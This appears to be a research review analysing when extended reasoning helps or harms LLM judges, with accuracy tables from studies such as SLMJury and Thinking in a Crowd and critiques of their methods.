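Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found in *SLMJury* that thinking often made models worse at judging mathematics. They tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters, 13 of which could give both a quick and a considered verdict. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and another model's attempt, and decided whether the attempt was correct. Judges had up to 10 tokens for a quick verdict and up to 8,192 for a considered one. A program determined the correct verdicts by comparing final answers.

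The table shows accuracy with a quick verdict and then with a considered one. GSM-Plus contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains competition problems. In WinoGrande, the solver works out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Judge | GSM-Plus | MATH | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.0% → 85.5% | 91.3% → 79.5% | 58.5% → 65.7% | 61.6% → 68.3% |
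| Qwen3-4B | 97.7% → 91.6% | 93.8% → 92.7% | 71.4% → 94.6% | 76.5% → 85.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.2% → 91.6% | 94.1% → 93.5% | 93.2% → 94.7% | 84.9% → 85.9% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0% → 90.3% | 92.1% → 91.9% | 93.9% → 92.7% | 86.0% → 85.5% |

These results don't contradict the gains on RewardBench, because the judges there had to work out for themselves which mathematics was right. Here the judge had a reference answer and only had to check whether the two final answers agreed. The two tasks therefore offer different opportunities for error, even though both are labelled "mathematics".

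Qwen2.5-3B's extra errors were concentrated on attempts with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. Laddha and colleagues think that the judge followed the plausible steps instead of checking the final answer. This looks like a rule-based mistake caused by thinking, since crediting sound steps is a good rule in many exams but doesn't apply when only the final answer counts. However, the prompt for quick verdicts included an instruction to look only at the final answer, while the other prompt had an instruction to reason step by step instead. Losing the first instruction may explain some of the fall in accuracy, and adding it to the step-by-step prompt would show how much.

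The 23-point rise for Qwen3-4B on WinoGrande is also hard to explain. Laddha and colleagues attribute it to deciding step by step what the ambiguous word refers to, which doesn't fit in ten tokens. But the prompt included the reference answer, so the judge didn't need to decide this. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B was already right 85.9 per cent of the time with a quick verdict, so the task wasn't too hard to do in ten tokens. Qwen3-4B may instead have had a tendency that caused errors on this dataset, such as relying on its own answer over the reference, as Lee and colleagues' judges did with false references. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether thinking improved its understanding or interrupted such a tendency.

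In Laddha and colleagues' results for mathematics, a judge's starting accuracy predicts whether thinking helps or hurts better than the subject does. They conclude instead that the subject determines whether thinking helps, and not the judge's ability. Across 39 combinations of a judge and a mathematics dataset, thinking raised accuracy in all 13 where the quick verdicts were less than 90 per cent accurate, and lowered it in 22 of the other 26. The difference arises partly because a judge that is right 98 per cent of the time has very little to gain.

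Accuracy can also have a ceiling well below 100 per cent. On HellaSwag, which asks how a passage continues, six of the judges scored between 79.2 and 79.7 per cent with considered verdicts. The prompt gave them the right option, so it would be odd if they all failed on the same fifth of the attempts. The program that labelled the attempts right or wrong may have misread many of their final answers. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that it may mislabel some, though they expect only a small fraction. If many labels are wrong, more thinking could not have raised the scores much, and the lack of a gain is only weak evidence about the judges.

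### More effort from larger judges

All these judges are small, and developers often use much larger ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The judges checked 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro against verified ones, on very difficult questions from an exam written for AI systems. Their accuracy averaged 96.5 per cent across 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort, and differed by only 0.1 percentage points between low and default effort.

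The experiment had little chance of detecting a gain from more thinking, so this result doesn't establish that a capable judge gains nothing from it. The reference answer made most of the verdicts easy even when the questions were hard, and all 60 combinations gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers. The judges also did some thinking even at low effort, and in Zhao, Hooi and Ng's experiments most of the gain came from the first small amount of thinking.

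Vaugrante and Hagendorff's method of deciding which verdicts were right could also hide rule-based mistakes. They took the majority verdict as correct where at least 90 per cent of the combinations agreed, and settled the remaining 47 answers by hand. A rule-based mistake that nearly all the judges shared would therefore count as a correct verdict, and a judge that avoided it by reasoning would be marked wrong. Such shared mistakes are plausible, since Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of different judges are correlated.

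Changing the effort changed about 2 per cent of the verdicts, or 12 in 600, but accuracy hardly moved. Among the 47 disputed answers, it changed 13.5 per cent of the verdicts, yet accuracy shifted by only 0.3 points. The corrections and the new errors must have nearly cancelled out. Some of these verdicts would probably have changed if the researchers had run the judge again at the same effort, so the changes may not be due to thinking at all.

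The instructions affected the kind of error much more than effort did. With the shortest prompt, 81.3 per cent of the judges' errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. With the longest, which supplied new rules through detailed principles and examples, the share was 52.4 per cent. Changing the effort supplied no new rules and moved the share by only 2.3 points. If a judge's leniency comes from a rule about how closely an answer must match the reference, these figures fit the prediction that more thinking leaves a rule in place unless something calls it into question.

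### Right verdicts that thinking overturns

An average gain can hide cases in which thinking replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counted similar cases in question answering rather than judging. Two models each answered 6,828 multiple-choice questions from a school science dataset, once without thinking and once with it.

| Answer without thinking | Answer with thinking | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
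|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 10.91% | 20.45% |
| Right | Wrong | 1.05% | 7.50% |
| Right | Right | 85.31% | 62.60% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.72% | 9.45% |

With thinking, Qwen got about 1 in 80 of its originally right answers wrong, and Hunyuan about 1 in 9. Both corrected far more answers than they spoiled. The thinking runs did not include the quick answers, so "overturned" means only that two separate runs disagreed. Some of these disagreements, in both directions, would also have occurred between two quick runs or two thinking runs.

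The researchers then added short notes to the questions, some of them false. One question asks which figure of speech describes a restaurant that nobody visits any more because it is too crowded. The answer is a paradox, but a false note defined a paradox as an exaggeration. Without notes, thinking added 9.9 points to Qwen's accuracy and 13.0 to Hunyuan's. With two false notes, it added 2.2 points to Qwen's and subtracted 1.1 from Hunyuan's. Qwen was more accurate with thinking under every condition, although the benefit almost disappeared with two false notes. *Thinking in a Crowd* therefore goes too far, in Qwen's case, when it concludes that thinking reinforces errors when the information is wrong. An AI evaluator may be less vulnerable to false information because it is instructed to check the statements it reads.

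A case from Zhang and colleagues shows why a count of overturned verdicts should be interpreted with care. A judge compared two responses to a medical question that involved testing a patient's sense of vibration. Without thinking, it chose the right response, mainly because that response was more detailed and settled on a single option. With thinking, it decided that a different option must be correct, the one about a 128 Hz tuning fork, and chose the other response. Zhang and colleagues use the case to illustrate how reasoning can bring in irrelevant considerations. But the first verdict was right largely by luck, because the judge relied on the same preference for detail that misled it about the factors of 7, and thinking replaced that rule with a mistaken belief about the subject.

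Zhang and colleagues also found signs that the harm from thinking is partly predictable. They trained a small program to determine, from the text of each comparison, whether the judge should think. For one pair of models based on Llama, thinking about every comparison gave 79.9 per cent accuracy. Thinking only where the program selected it gave 80.9 per cent at about 70 per cent of the cost. The difference is small, but it suggests that thinking does more harm than good on some recognisable kinds of comparison. The judges could not identify these comparisons on their own. When the Qwen3 judges were asked whether they needed to think about a comparison, their answer was yes more than 99 per cent of the time.

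Discussion with other judges can also overturn right verdicts. Laddha and colleagues had three copies of Qwen3-4B give verdicts, criticise one another's reasons and then revise. The result was 87.0 per cent accurate, compared with 87.8 per cent for one copy alone. In 35 to 40 per cent of the cases where the copies disagreed at first, the others' arguments led a copy to abandon the right verdict. The discussion was a kind of second check, but it lowered accuracy because a copy with a wrong rule could argue for that rule.

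Instructions can also make reasoning before a verdict more harmful. When Laddha and colleagues told Phi-4-mini to be a strict judge, its accuracy fell from 88.2 to 86.9 per cent when it answered immediately and from 87.6 to 75.7 per cent when it reasoned first. It began to reject correct answers, and a longer analysis gave it more chances to find fault. The same instruction barely affected Qwen3-14B either way, so this may be a weakness of smaller judges.

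### How the five predictions fare

None of the five predictions has clearly failed, but only one has strong support from judges, and only in part.

| Prediction | Result for AI evaluators | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecking or voting makes slips rarer | Untested | A count of verdicts that contradict their own reasoning, before and after a recheck or vote |
| Thinking corrects a wrong rule only if it brings up a countersign | Partly supported | A check of whether the reasoning behind each corrected verdict mentions the countersign |
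| Longer thinking corrects faulty reasoning, up to a limit | Gain supported, limit untested | Accuracy at several lengths of thinking, without a reference answer |
| Thinking doesn't supply missing facts | Weakly supported | A test of which facts the judge has stored |
| Thinking recovers some facts that the judge has stored but not recalled | Untested | The same test, with verdicts both with and without thinking |

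The small gains from voting are consistent with the first prediction. They suggest that slips caused few of the errors, and voting may still have removed the slips there were. The sample also wasn't chosen to contain slips. Laddha and colleagues found an even smaller gain from combining different judges. Their best panel of three scored 89.61 per cent, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single judge. They think the leading judges share most of their mistakes.

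For wrong rules, the case of the factors of 7 shows the predicted process, and in the case of the strict instruction to Phi-4-mini, thinking was used to apply a bad rule instead of checking it. Each is a single example. The result closest to a counterexample is that thinking reduced the judges' preference for the first response, although the text contained no countersign to that rule. The prediction should probably allow for the possibility that a judge may also abandon a rule because thinking has given it a better basis for its judgment.

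All three sizes of model in Jayarao and colleagues' experiment gained between 19 and 21 points in Reasoning, which supports the third prediction. The falls in mathematics that Laddha and colleagues report are not clear evidence of the limit, because they compared only two settings and the longer one came with a different prompt. An analysis can also go wrong by following someone else's bad steps rather than by accumulating errors over too many steps of its own.

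The evidence on missing facts is weak because researchers haven't established which facts the judges lacked. One of the collections Zhang and colleagues used has a "knowledge" category of college-level questions from 14 disciplines, including physics and chemistry, and some of these may need calculation as well as facts. A small average gain there could mean that thinking had no effect, or that it recovered some forgotten facts and introduced about as many false ones. The last two predictions differ on which of these happens, so the category average can't test either.

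### Starting accuracy or type of error?

A rival explanation is that extra thinking mainly harms easy judgements. Starting accuracy alone could then explain the results, without distinguishing types of error. The mathematics results in *SLMJury* fit this explanation well. They are also consistent with the taxonomy, since a strong judge with a reference has few errors left for thinking to correct, but the taxonomy did not predict that starting accuracy would matter so much.

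The RewardBench results fit the taxonomy better, because some categories started with similar accuracy but improved by very different amounts. The table compares Safety with Reasoning for the three models that Jayarao and colleagues tested.

| Model | Safety without thinking | Gain from thinking | Reasoning without thinking | Gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.8% | 0.3 points | 51.5% | 18.8 points |
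| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.6% | 0.1 points | 65.8% | 21.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.2% | 3.5 points | 77.1% | 19.0 points |

Starting accuracy alone does not explain why the models' gains differed between Safety and Reasoning. The difference makes sense if the judges could work out the right verdict in Reasoning but lacked a standard in Safety. A rubric raised the two larger models' Safety accuracy by 12.9 and 11.2 points, which supports this explanation for them. The rubric lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 47.8 to 44.0 per cent. That model may have been unable to apply a standard even when it had one, in which case neither more thinking nor more information would be enough.
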